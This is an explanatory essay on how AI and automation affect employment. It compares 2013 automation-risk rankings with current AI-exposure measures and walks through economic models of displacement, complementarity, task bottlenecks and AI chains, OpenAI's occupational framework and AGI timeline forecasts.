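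The most quoted ranking of the previous decade, from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), put jobs in a very different order. The two Oxford researchers and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by whether computers and robots could take them over. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels from nine O\*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, knowledge of the fine arts, negotiation and caring for others. They used the model to estimate the probability that machines could do each of 702 occupations.

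The nine ratings stood for three abilities that engineers could not yet build: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026, *Rethinking Automation Risk*). A job that needed a lot of any of these was classed as hard to automate. Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 0.70. The figure was an estimate of what would be technically possible over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, though many people took it as a forecast that half of all jobs would vanish.

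Comparing this with graphic designers' exposure to current AI requires a score that accounts for image generation. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published an index of exposure to generative AI in 2025. On that index, graphic and multimedia designers have an average task exposure of 49 percent, according to Singulariki, a site that matches such scores to US job titles. That places them at the 88th percentile of 427 occupations, and the score is 7 points higher than in 2023. Gizmodo reports that in 2024 BLS singled out 18 "artificial intelligence related occupations", including graphic designers, paralegals and technical writers.

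| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation, 2013 | Exposure to current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet maker | 0.92 | Low, because most of the tasks are physical |
| Plumber | 0.35 | Low, with seven measures in agreement |
| Electrician | 0.15 | Low or moderate in the BLS categories |
| Graphic designer | 0.08 | High, at the 88th percentile of the ILO index |

The cabinet maker's entry in the last column is an inference from the very low 2023 ratings for physical tasks and for trades entered through an apprenticeship.

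Frey and Osborne's model rated designers as nearly safe because it counted originality and artistic knowledge as obstacles to automation. Image generators have since removed much of that obstacle, and designers deliver files, so there is no physical barrier either. The model rated cabinet makers at much higher risk than plumbers, probably because cabinet makers seldom work in cramped spaces and negotiate little, though their work requires dexterity, which also counted as an obstacle. Chatbots don't change the work at the bench, which faces competition from computer-controlled cutters and whatever robots follow them.

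Combining the two measures into one score hides the difference between them. The *Graphic Designers* page on the website AI Job Watch lists Frey and Osborne's 8.2 percent probability of computerisation beside a generative-AI exposure of 83 out of 100, and gives the job an overall risk score of 36, labelled "moderate". That score doesn't describe exposure to either technology, so it doesn't help a designer decide whether to retrain.

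Broady and colleagues have checked part of Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking against later changes in employment. They took the 80 occupations with the highest and lowest scores in Microsoft's Copilot study, matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and tracked employment from 2019 to 2024. It fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6 percent in those with a probability between 0.30 and 0.70. Both groups did worse than the low-risk occupations.

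Some of Frey and Osborne's predictions look very good. They gave telemarketers a 0.99 probability of automation and switchboard operators 0.96, and employment in these jobs fell by 51 and 47 percent respectively. Others look poor. Fork-lift and industrial truck drivers had a probability of 0.93, but their employment grew by 28 percent, and employment of technical writers, at 0.89, grew by 9 percent. Employment of roofers' helpers fell by 42 percent, while employment of roofers, whom Frey and Osborne thought easier to automate, rose by 5 percent.

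The 3 percent average also depends heavily on one occupation, models, which grew by 131 percent. Broady and colleagues count every occupation equally, and without models the high-risk occupations shrank by about 6 percent on average, the same as the moderate-risk ones. The 70 occupations are not a cross-section of the economy, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. The results support the modest claim that the 2013 ranking contained some information, mostly about clerical and telephone work.

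The popular reading of the 47 percent figure has fared much worse. Total US employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026). This doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who had not forecast a fall, but it should have stopped people from reading a probability of automation as a probability of unemployment.

Even in 2013, the ranking placed both white-collar and blue-collar jobs at high risk. The white-collar jobs included telemarketers, brokerage clerks and proofreaders, and the blue-collar jobs included cement masons, tyre builders and roofers. Most of these jobs required little originality or persuasion.

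### Two kinds of risk in the Canadian trades

In *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons*, a Statistics Canada study, Leanage and Mehdi (2026) measure exposure to AI and exposure to automation separately. They cover 19 skilled trades in which workers can earn a certificate in every province and territory, including plumber, carpenter, machinist, cook and hairstylist. They use "automation" to mean only machines doing simple, routine, non-cognitive work.

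For AI they use the complementarity-adjusted exposure index, which Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund described in 2023. It starts from Felten and colleagues' ability-based score and lowers it for jobs in which a person is likely to stay in charge:

*adjusted exposure* = *exposure* × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

Here θ (theta) is a complementarity score between 0 and 1, and θ_min is the lowest score of any occupation. Theta is based on O\*NET ratings of factors such as face-to-face contact, responsibility for other people's health, the consequences of a mistake and the length of training. For example, if two jobs both have an exposure of 6.5 and the lowest theta is 0.40, the job with a theta of 0.75 has an adjusted exposure of 6.5 × 0.65, or about 4.2. The job with a theta of 0.45 has an adjusted exposure of 6.5 × 0.95, or about 6.2.

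Leanage and Mehdi also classify jobs by both exposure and complementarity. They split 490 Canadian occupations at the median of each measure into three groups: low exposure, high exposure with high complementarity, and high exposure with low complementarity. Registered nurses, physicians, teachers and engineers have high exposure and high complementarity. Data entry clerks, general office support workers, web designers and database analysts are also highly exposed, but have low complementarity.

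A nurse and a data entry clerk both spend part of the day putting information into a computer. AI can draft the nurse's notes and look up a drug interaction, but the nurse still has to notice that the patient has turned grey, give the injection and be responsible for the dose. The clerk's employer wants only an accurate record and has little reason to care whether a person typed it. In an earlier estimate, Statistics Canada put about 60 percent of the country's employees in highly exposed jobs, with AI likely to complement the work of about half of them.

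Theta is a judgement about where people will want to keep a person involved. It isn't based on wages or hiring, so a high score doesn't establish that AI has raised the demand for nurses. It is still a better guide than exposure alone, which would group nurses with clerks.

All 19 trades fall in the low-exposure group. Only about half of all occupations do, because the dividing line is the median. But Leanage and Mehdi estimate that 20.3 percent of workers in these trades face a high risk of automation by machines, compared with 12.8 percent in other occupations. High risk means at least a 70 percent chance that machines could transform the job.

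The study calculated the risk for individual workers because two people with the same job title can use quite different skills. One carpenter may spend the week persuading clients and supervising apprentices, while another nails together identical frames. The data come from a 2016 survey that included few tradespeople, so the range of uncertainty for the trades is wide, from 14.1 to 26.5 percent, compared with 11.7 to 13.9 percent for other workers. The two ranges narrowly miss overlapping, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The survey also predates a decade of new machinery.

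About four in five of these tradespeople were not at high risk even from machines. Leanage and Mehdi point out that the risk depends on the repetitive tasks within a trade, and some workers do far more of these than others.

### Growth and decline inside each collar

BLS's projections for 2025 to 2035 show that collar colour does little to predict where jobs are likely to grow. Of the 22 major occupational groups they cover, the table lists those that fit fairly clearly into one collar, in order of projected growth, fastest first.

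| Occupational group | Collar | Projected change in employment, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | White | +7.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | White | +6.8% |
| Business and financial operations | White | +5.5% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | Blue | +5.4% |
| Construction and extraction | Blue | +5.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | Blue | +4.3% |
| *All occupations* | | *+3.5%* |
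| Legal | White | +2.9% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | White | +1.5% |
| Production | Blue | −0.4% |
| Sales and related | White | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | White | −4.0% |

White-collar groups are at both ends of the table. Growth in computing and office support differs by 11.3 percentage points, although both groups work at screens and do many tasks that language models do well. Construction and factory production differ by 5.5 points. Healthcare support, which includes home carers and doesn't fit clearly into either the white-collar or blue-collar category, has the fastest growth, at 13.3 percent.

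Exposure to AI explains some of the differences in projected growth among desk jobs, but it can raise employment as well as lower it. BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent as AI lets computers handle more calls. It expects AI to raise demand for data scientists, whose employment it projects will grow by 35 percent. Web developers are in the same top exposure category as customer service representatives, yet their employment is projected to grow by nearly 4 percent. According to TechInformed, BLS does not attribute the steepest declines to AI alone. Telephone operators are losing work to automated phone systems, and data entry keyers to a mixture of AI, scanning software and mobile devices that capture data at the source.

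Most of the differences between the manual groups have little to do with language models. Electricity demand, an ageing population and the volume of building all affect the figures.

The projections' treatment of AI deserves some scepticism. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, BLS says it assumes technology will progress at about its historical pace and adjusts for new developments only where the evidence is convincing. Its adjustments for AI are mostly in computing, arts and design, business administration and law. BLS acknowledges that progress could now be faster. If it is, the white-collar figures are the most likely to be wrong, perhaps including the 7.3 percent for computing, which depends on demand for software growing faster than AI's ability to write it.

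A job can also be classified as blue-collar even though its tasks are white-collar. US statistics class the people who program computer-controlled machine tools as production workers, alongside assembly-line workers, but these programmers write instructions on a screen. Tomlinson and colleagues gave them a Microsoft score of 0.44, above telemarketers at 0.40 and far above roofers at 0.01. Broady and colleagues list the same 0.44 under the people who operate the tools.

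### Features that sort jobs better

Four questions about a job are a better guide than its collar colour to which technology threatens it and how much: whether its output is digital, whether its workplace is standardised, whether someone can quickly check the result, and whether a person must be present or legally answerable. The table applies these questions to the jobs above. Its entries are rough judgements, and an individual worker's tasks may differ.

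| Job | Digital output? | Standardised workplace? | Quick to check? | Person present or answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Graphic designer | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Registered nurse | Records only | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Cabinet maker in a workshop | No | Mostly | Mostly | Rarely |
| Electrician on a new building | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
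| Plumber doing repairs | No | No | Partly | Yes |

**Digital output** determines how much of a job language and image models can do. O\*NET's *Graphic Designers* profile ranks entering information into a computer to create layouts as the job's most important task, followed by reviewing the finished layouts. A model can attempt both without a body. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built the scoring scheme in *US Job Market Visualizer*, a tool for browsing BLS data, around this feature. Its instructions tell a language model to score a job at least 7 out of 10 if someone could do all of it from a home office. They give example scores of 2 to 3 for electricians and plumbers, 4 to 5 for registered nurses, 8 to 9 for graphic designers and 10 for data entry clerks.

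Karpathy supplied those numbers in advance as examples, not findings, and the site carries a warning that it isn't a serious economic publication. The scheme is useful mainly because it makes explicit an assumption in many other scores. It easily separates roofers from web developers but is much weaker at separating web developers from customer service representatives, whose jobs are both digital.

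Exposure to robots and machine tools depends partly on **how standardised the workplace is**. BLS's *Electricians* profile describes travel between sites and work that is sometimes in cramped spaces or at great heights. It also describes wiring a new building as often less complicated than maintaining an old one, because the wires are easier to reach. Jobs done under the same licence therefore differ considerably in how easily machines could do them.

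Robots have improved faster than many people expected in 2013. Broady and colleagues describe one that plays badminton and a humanoid that recovers when it drops an object. Long sequences of work are harder. Nordqvist cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which reports that the leading system succeeded 89.4 percent of the time on a set of 18 short handling tasks. In a 2025 competition on longer household jobs, which combine planning, moving around and handling objects, the winning team completed 12.4 percent. Both tests took place in simulated rooms, without the corroded fittings and unlabelled pipes of a real house, but robots have had another year to improve since then.

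Herbert Simon's point about controlling the surroundings applies here too, since employers can move the work somewhere orderly. BLS projects that the number of cooks will grow by 7 percent over the decade while the number of food preparation workers falls by 3 percent, as kitchens buy more ingredients that a supplier has already washed and cut. The chopping moved to the supplier without anyone building a machine to do it in a crowded restaurant kitchen. Builders do much the same when they order prefabricated parts, but a plumber has to repair a leak where it is.

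Employers can more easily use a machine's output when it can be checked quickly. Someone can compare a typed record with the original form in seconds, and a programmer can run a test to see whether code works. Quick checks also help developers train AI systems by trial and feedback, because that method needs a clear signal of success. A wiring fault, however, may stay hidden behind plaster for years, so the customer has to rely on the electrician's judgement.

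Design falls in between. A client can see at once whether a poster looks wrong, but may need months to learn whether a new logo has helped the business. For a cheap flyer, it is enough that it looks right, so a shop owner may be content with an image generator. A company changing its name will probably want someone who can explain why the design should work.

Requirements for physical presence and legal responsibility limit how far AI can replace workers, even in exposed jobs. A dental hygienist has to be with the patient. Most American states require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence, and their work must follow building regulations. An AI system can draft the authorisation for a drug refill, but a licensed person must take responsibility for it.

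Licensing protects an occupation more reliably than it protects the number of jobs in it. Experienced electricians already direct helpers and apprentices, and if AI took over their planning and paperwork, each might oversee more sites, so fewer might be needed for the same work. Legal responsibility is also the least permanent of the four features, because lawmakers can change who may sign off on work without any advance in technology.

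## When automating tasks replaces workers and when it complements them

Employment has grown in some jobs and shrunk in others that were similarly exposed to computers. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of American accounting clerks and of stock and inventory clerks. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, according to Autor and Thompson (2025) in *Expertise*.

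Whether automating a task replaces workers or complements them depends on what happens after the machine takes over. The employer saves money, customers may buy more, and the worker has time for other tasks, if any remain that need a person.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, follow these effects through the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

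*wage bill* = *value added* × *labour share*

Value added is what an industry earns after paying its suppliers, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. When a machine takes over a task, the labour share falls because money that paid a person now pays for the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The machine also has a productivity effect: it makes production cheaper, so value added grows and employers need more people for the tasks machines still can't do.

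Either effect can be larger. If automation lowers the labour share from 60 to 50 percent, value added has to grow by 20 percent to keep the wage bill unchanged. A technology that saves a lot of money might raise it that much, but one that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces will not. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replaced staff without working very well. On this view, a mediocre chatbot can harm workers more than an excellent one. Automation is also better for labour demand where wages are high, because each hour of work it replaces saves more money.

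These effects alone would have shrunk labour's share of income long ago. The creation of new tasks that people do better than machines kept it up, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread through American farming between about 1850 and 1870, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. But demand for labour in the whole economy rose as activity moved into industry, where new factory and office jobs helped to raise the labour share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

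Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect contributed per year to growth in the wage bill per person in the United States since the Second World War.

| Effect | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| *Total growth of the wage bill per person* | *+2.5%* | *+1.33%* |

Two smaller effects, which the table omits, account for the difference. New tasks offset almost all of the work lost to automation in the first period and half of the work lost in the second.

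Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation and new tasks from changes in each industry's labour share, rather than observing tasks directly. Where wages and the cost of capital could not explain a change, they counted a fall as automation and a rise as new tasks. Their estimates were consistent with other measures of automation and new work. But the method assumes competitive markets, so if firms in an industry gained the power to raise their prices, it would count the resulting fall in the labour share as automation. The slowdown in new tasks is probably real, but the exact figures are less certain.

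There is more direct evidence that new tasks matter. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research on the job titles people wrote on census and survey forms. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of US workers held jobs that had not existed before 1970. They earned more than similar workers in older occupations, and the premium was four times larger when the new work came from technology than when it came from changing tastes or an ageing population. The premium shrank as more people learned the skills.

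The people who get the new work are seldom the ones who lost the old. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), for example, that factory workers rarely became computer programmers. Workers under 30 and workers with degrees are the most likely to do the new work. In 1950, much of it was in factories and offices. Now most of the new work for people without a degree is in health and personal services, which pay less. New tasks can therefore keep up overall demand for workers without helping a particular 50-year-old clerk.

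### How much more customers buy

For a single occupation, the productivity effect depends mostly on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, nine workers lose their jobs. If a lower price raises demand to 200 a day, the firm has to hire ten more.

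A short calculation shows where the balance tips. Suppose that AI cuts the labour in each unit by a share *c*, that labour is the only cost, and that sellers pass on the whole saving. The price falls to (1 − *c*) of its old level. With an elasticity of *e*, customers now buy (1 − *c*)^(−*e*) times as many units, each of which takes (1 − *c*) times as much labour. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

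*employment factor* = (1 − *c*)^(1 − *e*)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Units sold when AI saves 20% of the labour | Employment when AI saves 20% | Employment when AI saves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −29% |
| 1 | +25% | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% | +41% |

When the price elasticity of demand is below 1, customers don't buy enough extra to keep all the workers busy. When it is above 1, the occupation grows even though each unit takes less work. The more work automation saves, the larger the job losses or gains.

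The assumptions behind this formula mostly make the outlook for jobs look better than it is. Labour is almost never the only cost. If materials make up half the price, cutting labour by 20 percent lowers the price by only 10 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 6 percent instead of rising by 12 percent, and the elasticity needed to keep employment steady rises from 1 to about 2.1. Sellers also don't have to pass the saving on to customers. If they keep all of it as profit, prices and sales stay the same, and employment falls by the full 20 percent.

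The formula also assumes that every extra unit still needs a worker. If a machine can supply the finished product on its own, sales can grow enormously without any hiring.

Elasticity is hard to observe from inside a business. A firm that cuts its prices by a fifth may double its sales, but many of the new customers will have come from competitors, whose workers then have less to do. The effect on an occupation depends on how much more people buy from all firms together. That response may also weaken as the price keeps falling. A shop that has put off getting a website for years may buy one when it becomes cheap, but it is unlikely to buy a second.

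### Bottleneck tasks

So far we have counted an hour saved the same whichever task it came from. In many jobs, though, the tasks depend on one another. For example, a perfectly cut key has no value if the locksmith cut it for the wrong lock.

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. As Imas explains, the qualities of the steps in such a process multiply instead of adding up. This means one bad step can ruin the whole product, and improving any step makes all the others more valuable.

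Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker whose job has several tasks and whose employer can rent a machine for any of them. When the employer automates some of these tasks, the worker divides the same working day among the rest and can do each of them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a worker has four tasks and an eight-hour day, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities, so spending two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Now suppose the employer can rent machines that do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, the same quality the worker achieved.

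| Tasks automated | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | No worker | 16 |

Automating one of the four tasks more than doubles output, because the worker has a third more time for each of the other three and the gains multiply. Output would rise even if the machine did its task only half as well as the worker used to. The worker becomes more valuable to the employer, so pay can rise too.

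With three tasks automated, the worker spends all day on the fourth and does it four times as well as before. The fourth task is now a bottleneck, meaning that a person must still do it before the product is worth anything. Handing it to a machine of quality 2 would cut output by three quarters, so the employer has good reason to keep the worker until a machine reaches a quality of about 8 or is cheap enough that the savings outweigh the lost output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks complement each other, scores that add up the exposure of each task overstate how many workers AI will displace.

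The example's weak point is its assumption that quality keeps rising as the worker spends more time. An accountant given four times as long to sign a tax return does not sign it four times better. Once extra time stops improving quality, the freed hours are useful only if there are more returns to sign, so the outcome again depends on elasticity.

Imas also concludes that firms have the strongest incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the employer spends the $10 million and keeps paying the wage. If that task was the only one left, the employer saves the whole wage. Imas therefore considers long-haul truck drivers and warehouse pickers to be in more danger than management consultants, even though consultants are much more exposed to AI.

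This is a useful correction to exposure rankings, but "few tasks" is hard to measure. The 2023 ratings covered an average of 19 O\*NET tasks per occupation. The number of tasks listed is a poor guide to how many of them would keep a person employed, so the comparison depends on judging which tasks matter.

Some evidence from real firms supports the focus mechanism. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) that firms' demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks to AI rises. The fall is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the others. The overall effect on employment was modest, since firms that adopted AI also grew.

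### Why the order of the tasks matters

The O-ring model doesn't account for the order of tasks, but in practice one task usually follows another. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that this sequencing can lead employers to automate more than exposure scores imply. In their model, a person has to check AI's output unless it goes straight into another AI step. They call a run of such steps an AI chain, and the person checks only its final output. Adding a step to the chain therefore requires no extra check, but it makes an error more likely.

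Consider a data scientist who analyses data and then writes a report on it. Suppose that checking a piece of AI work takes 20 minutes, and that the AI has to start again if the work fails the check. The AI gets the analysis right eight times in ten and the report right nine times in ten.

| Arrangement | Average time |
|---|---|
| Person does the analysis by hand | 20 minutes |
| AI does the analysis alone, with its own check | 20 / 0.8 = 25 minutes |
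| AI writes the report alone, with its own check | 20 / 0.9 = 22 minutes |
| AI does both, with one check at the end | 20 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 28 minutes |

If the analysis were a separate task, the person should do it, because that takes less time than having the AI do it and then checking the result. But if AI is already writing the report, having it do the analysis too adds only six minutes, compared with 20 by hand, so the employer gives the analysis to the AI even though the person is better at it.

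But if the chain also included a step that AI gets right only one time in ten, the average time would rise to more than four and a half hours. "That single task is going to undermine the entire operation," Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, said in an article by MIT's Sloan School of Management. A job is therefore easier to automate when its exposed tasks come one after another than when the same number are scattered among tasks that need a person.

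This also means that improvements in AI can have little effect for a long time and then a large effect all at once, when automating a longer chain of tasks becomes worthwhile. The effect on jobs is less clear. Demirer and colleagues find that AI could lead employers to define jobs more broadly, because each task takes less skill, or more narrowly, because work becomes easier to hand off between people.

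They tested the idea with the 2023 task ratings and Claude's usage records. The steps that people use AI for come in unbroken runs much more often than chance would produce. People are also more likely to use AI for a given kind of step in workflows where they use it for the steps on either side. They use AI for a smaller share of the steps in workflows where the exposed steps are scattered, even when the total exposure is the same.

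O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model infer it. They got similar results from a set of business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order. The records can't show whether AI passed its work from one step to the next without anyone checking it. Some of the pattern may arise because people in certain occupations use AI for everything.

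Gans and Goldfarb give a reason to think that exposure scores overstate displacement, while Demirer and colleagues give a reason to think they sometimes understate it. Both could be right about different jobs. A worker gains when the remaining task is valuable and hard to skip, and loses when it is a minor step that an employer would rather automate as part of a chain of AI-run steps.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

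Exposure scores also don't show whether automation took over the easier or the harder parts of a job. Computers took over the accounting clerk's easier tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the problem-solving. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over the hardest tasks, tracking stock and working out prices, and left mostly counting and shelving.

| | Employment, 1980–2018 | Average hourly pay after inflation |
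|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) |
| Stock and inventory clerks | +175% | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes expert tasks, which most people can't do without training. They assume that each worker must do all of an occupation's tasks that have not been automated. Automating the easy tasks therefore leaves a job that fewer people are qualified for, so pay rises and employment falls. Automating the expert tasks opens the job to more people, so employment rises and pay falls. Whether a task is expert depends on the occupation. Proofreading is a minor task for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so proofreading software helps professors and hurts editorial assistants.

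To test this on 303 US occupations, they measured expertise by the wording of official task descriptions rather than by anybody's opinion of the work. Their theory was that specialised work is described in rare words found mainly in one field. They then compared the task lists of 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had gone and which were new. Where an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall. Losing or gaining tasks had a different effect, as employment fell in occupations that lost tasks and rose in those that gained them.

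Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that accounting clerks may have declined simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1. The boom in warehousing and online shopping also raised demand for inventory clerks, but higher demand alone should have raised their pay, and it fell. A larger supply of people able to do the job better fits the combination of rising employment and falling pay.

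The accounting clerks' 39 percent also compares the average pay of whoever held the job in each year. If the less skilled clerks left, the average would rise even if nobody's pay did. So removing easy tasks complements the workers who stay in the job and may replace those who leave.

The same AI tool can complement some workers in an occupation and replace others. Autor and Thompson argue that coding assistants relieve senior software engineers of routine chores but take over the basic programming that was junior engineers' main skill. They predict rising pay for senior engineers and lower pay for beginners, possibly with more people entering the field. In medicine, tools that diagnose well could reduce doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners do more.

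Early evidence on AI weakly supports the same conclusion. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, advertised wages rose slightly more for jobs in which AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

The kind of task that gets automated can also change over time. Amazon's stock systems made warehouse work simpler and worse paid. Autor and Thompson expect that as robots take over the picking and packing, the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid, but much scarcer.

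### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), from OpenAI's economics team, tries to combine several of these forces. For each of 921 US occupations, it asks whether AI can do a meaningful share of the work, whether lower costs would raise demand enough to offset the labor saved, whether a person is still central to the remaining tasks, and whether people already use AI for the exposed tasks. Richmond answered the first question with the 2023 task ratings and the last with work-related ChatGPT conversations, and used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to judge demand and the need for a person.

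A person can be necessary for three kinds of reason.

| Human necessity | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory or accountability | The law requires a licensed person, or someone must answer for the result | Judges, lawyers |
| Relational | The service depends on trust, care, persuasion or teaching | Teachers |
| Physical | Someone has to act in the real world, including in-person care and inspection | Plumbers, physical therapists |

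Richmond doesn't count an occupation as necessary just because people prefer dealing with a person, so customer service representatives don't qualify even though many callers would rather talk to one. Even a necessary occupation can shrink, for example if each lawyer can handle far more cases and lower fees don't bring in many more clients.

The occupations fall into four groups based on the answers. The table also gives each group's unemployment rate in the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, with people grouped by their current or most recent job.

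| Group | Share of US jobs | What puts a job there | Unemployment, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too little extra demand | 3.3% to 3.6% (+0.3 points) |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | High exposure, a person still necessary, too little extra demand | 2.9% to 3.2% (+0.3 points) |
| Likely to grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough extra demand to offset the saving | 3.5% to 3.8% (+0.3 points) |
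| Less immediate change | 46% | Lower exposure, or no clear direction | 4.5% to 5.1% (+0.6 points) |

Unemployment rose most in the group that AI should affect least. Something else, such as a weaker economy, probably hit the less exposed jobs harder, and any effect of AI was probably too small to stand out, so the pattern doesn't show that AI protects the jobs it can do. The measure also misses young people who have never found a first job, because it groups unemployed people by their previous occupation. Payroll records of hiring at different ages are a better source for studying them.

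Richmond supports the groups with data on ChatGPT use, which is about three times as high in the high-risk jobs as in those with less immediate change. But AI can also do much more of the work in the high-risk jobs, 90 percent of working time compared with 27 percent. As a share of the work that AI could do, actual use is 26 percent in the high-risk group, 31 percent in the growing group, 22 percent in the reorganising group and 23 percent in the least affected group. The usage records mostly confirm that people use AI where it is useful, and they add little support for the judgements about demand and the need for humans.

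Richmond acknowledges that the elasticities are the weakest part of the scheme. The model used a description of each occupation to estimate how much more customers would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. It rated demand for graphic designers and software developers among the most elastic, and demand for firefighters among the least. Richmond calls the estimates largely consistent with published research, but for teachers the model gave 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.72 in a study from Wisconsin.

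Small errors in the elasticity estimate matter because the sorting depends on whether the net effect on employment is above or below zero. By the simple formula above, if AI saves 10 percent of the labour, an elasticity of 0.95 means a loss of half a percent of the jobs and 1.05 means a gain of half a percent. That difference can move an occupation from the high-risk group to the growing one, and no language model can estimate elasticity that precisely from a job description.

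OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the technology and recommends policies to governments in its reports. It gains if people believe that its product is powerful but will change most jobs instead of eliminating them, and one of its own models made the key judgements here. Richmond does say that the groups are not forecasts of job loss and that the scheme ignores how tasks depend on one another. The questions are worth asking about any job, but the percentages are much less trustworthy.

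The same approach gives slightly different results for Europe. *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) puts 14 percent of jobs at higher risk of automation, 27 percent in the reorganising group, 12 percent in the growing group and 47 percent in the group with less immediate change. Europe has more manufacturing, skilled trades and public services, and less office work that firms can deliver online. The median elasticity, again a model's estimate, is about 0.7. At that elasticity, employment in an occupation would fall by about 6 percent if AI saved 20 percent of the labour. Richmond had no European usage data to check the groups against.

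### How long complementing can last

People can keep working alongside machines for a long time. The economists Freund and Mann cite weavers, who continued to work in large numbers after power looms arrived, fixing faults and keeping several looms running at once. In chess, however, Autor and Thompson recall that teams of a person and a computer were better than either alone for only a short time, until computers improved so much that the person added nothing. They suspect that customer service may now be following the same path as chess.

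Automation stops complementing workers in any one job when a machine can do the last bottleneck task well and cheaply enough. The worker may have little warning. In the four-task example, output per worker is highest just before that point. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that such workers become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". High pay and plenty of work are therefore poor evidence that a job is safe, because a job one step from full automation might have both.

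*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models the same process for the economy as a whole. In its model, wages first rise with automation because the economy becomes more productive, then fall as machines displace more and more labour. In the long run, wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex tasks can get, because machines eventually do everything, but they can rise forever if there is no limit and enough hard tasks remain.

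However, keeping some tasks may not be enough to raise workers' wages. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that machines learn from the data that production creates. In their model, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly, but long-run wages stagnate while the economy grows explosively.

No theory can predict when the last bottlenecks will disappear, and forecasters disagree by more than 20 years. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

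The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The panel's dates are later partly because its milestone requires AI to master *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could master many of them years before the last one. But the AI Futures Project's milestone is also demanding, so most of the gap is a real disagreement, largely about whether AI will speed up AI research itself. The project's main evidence is an estimate that this speedup has already begun at one laboratory. AI has advanced quickly since the panel answered in April and May, which counts against its later dates.

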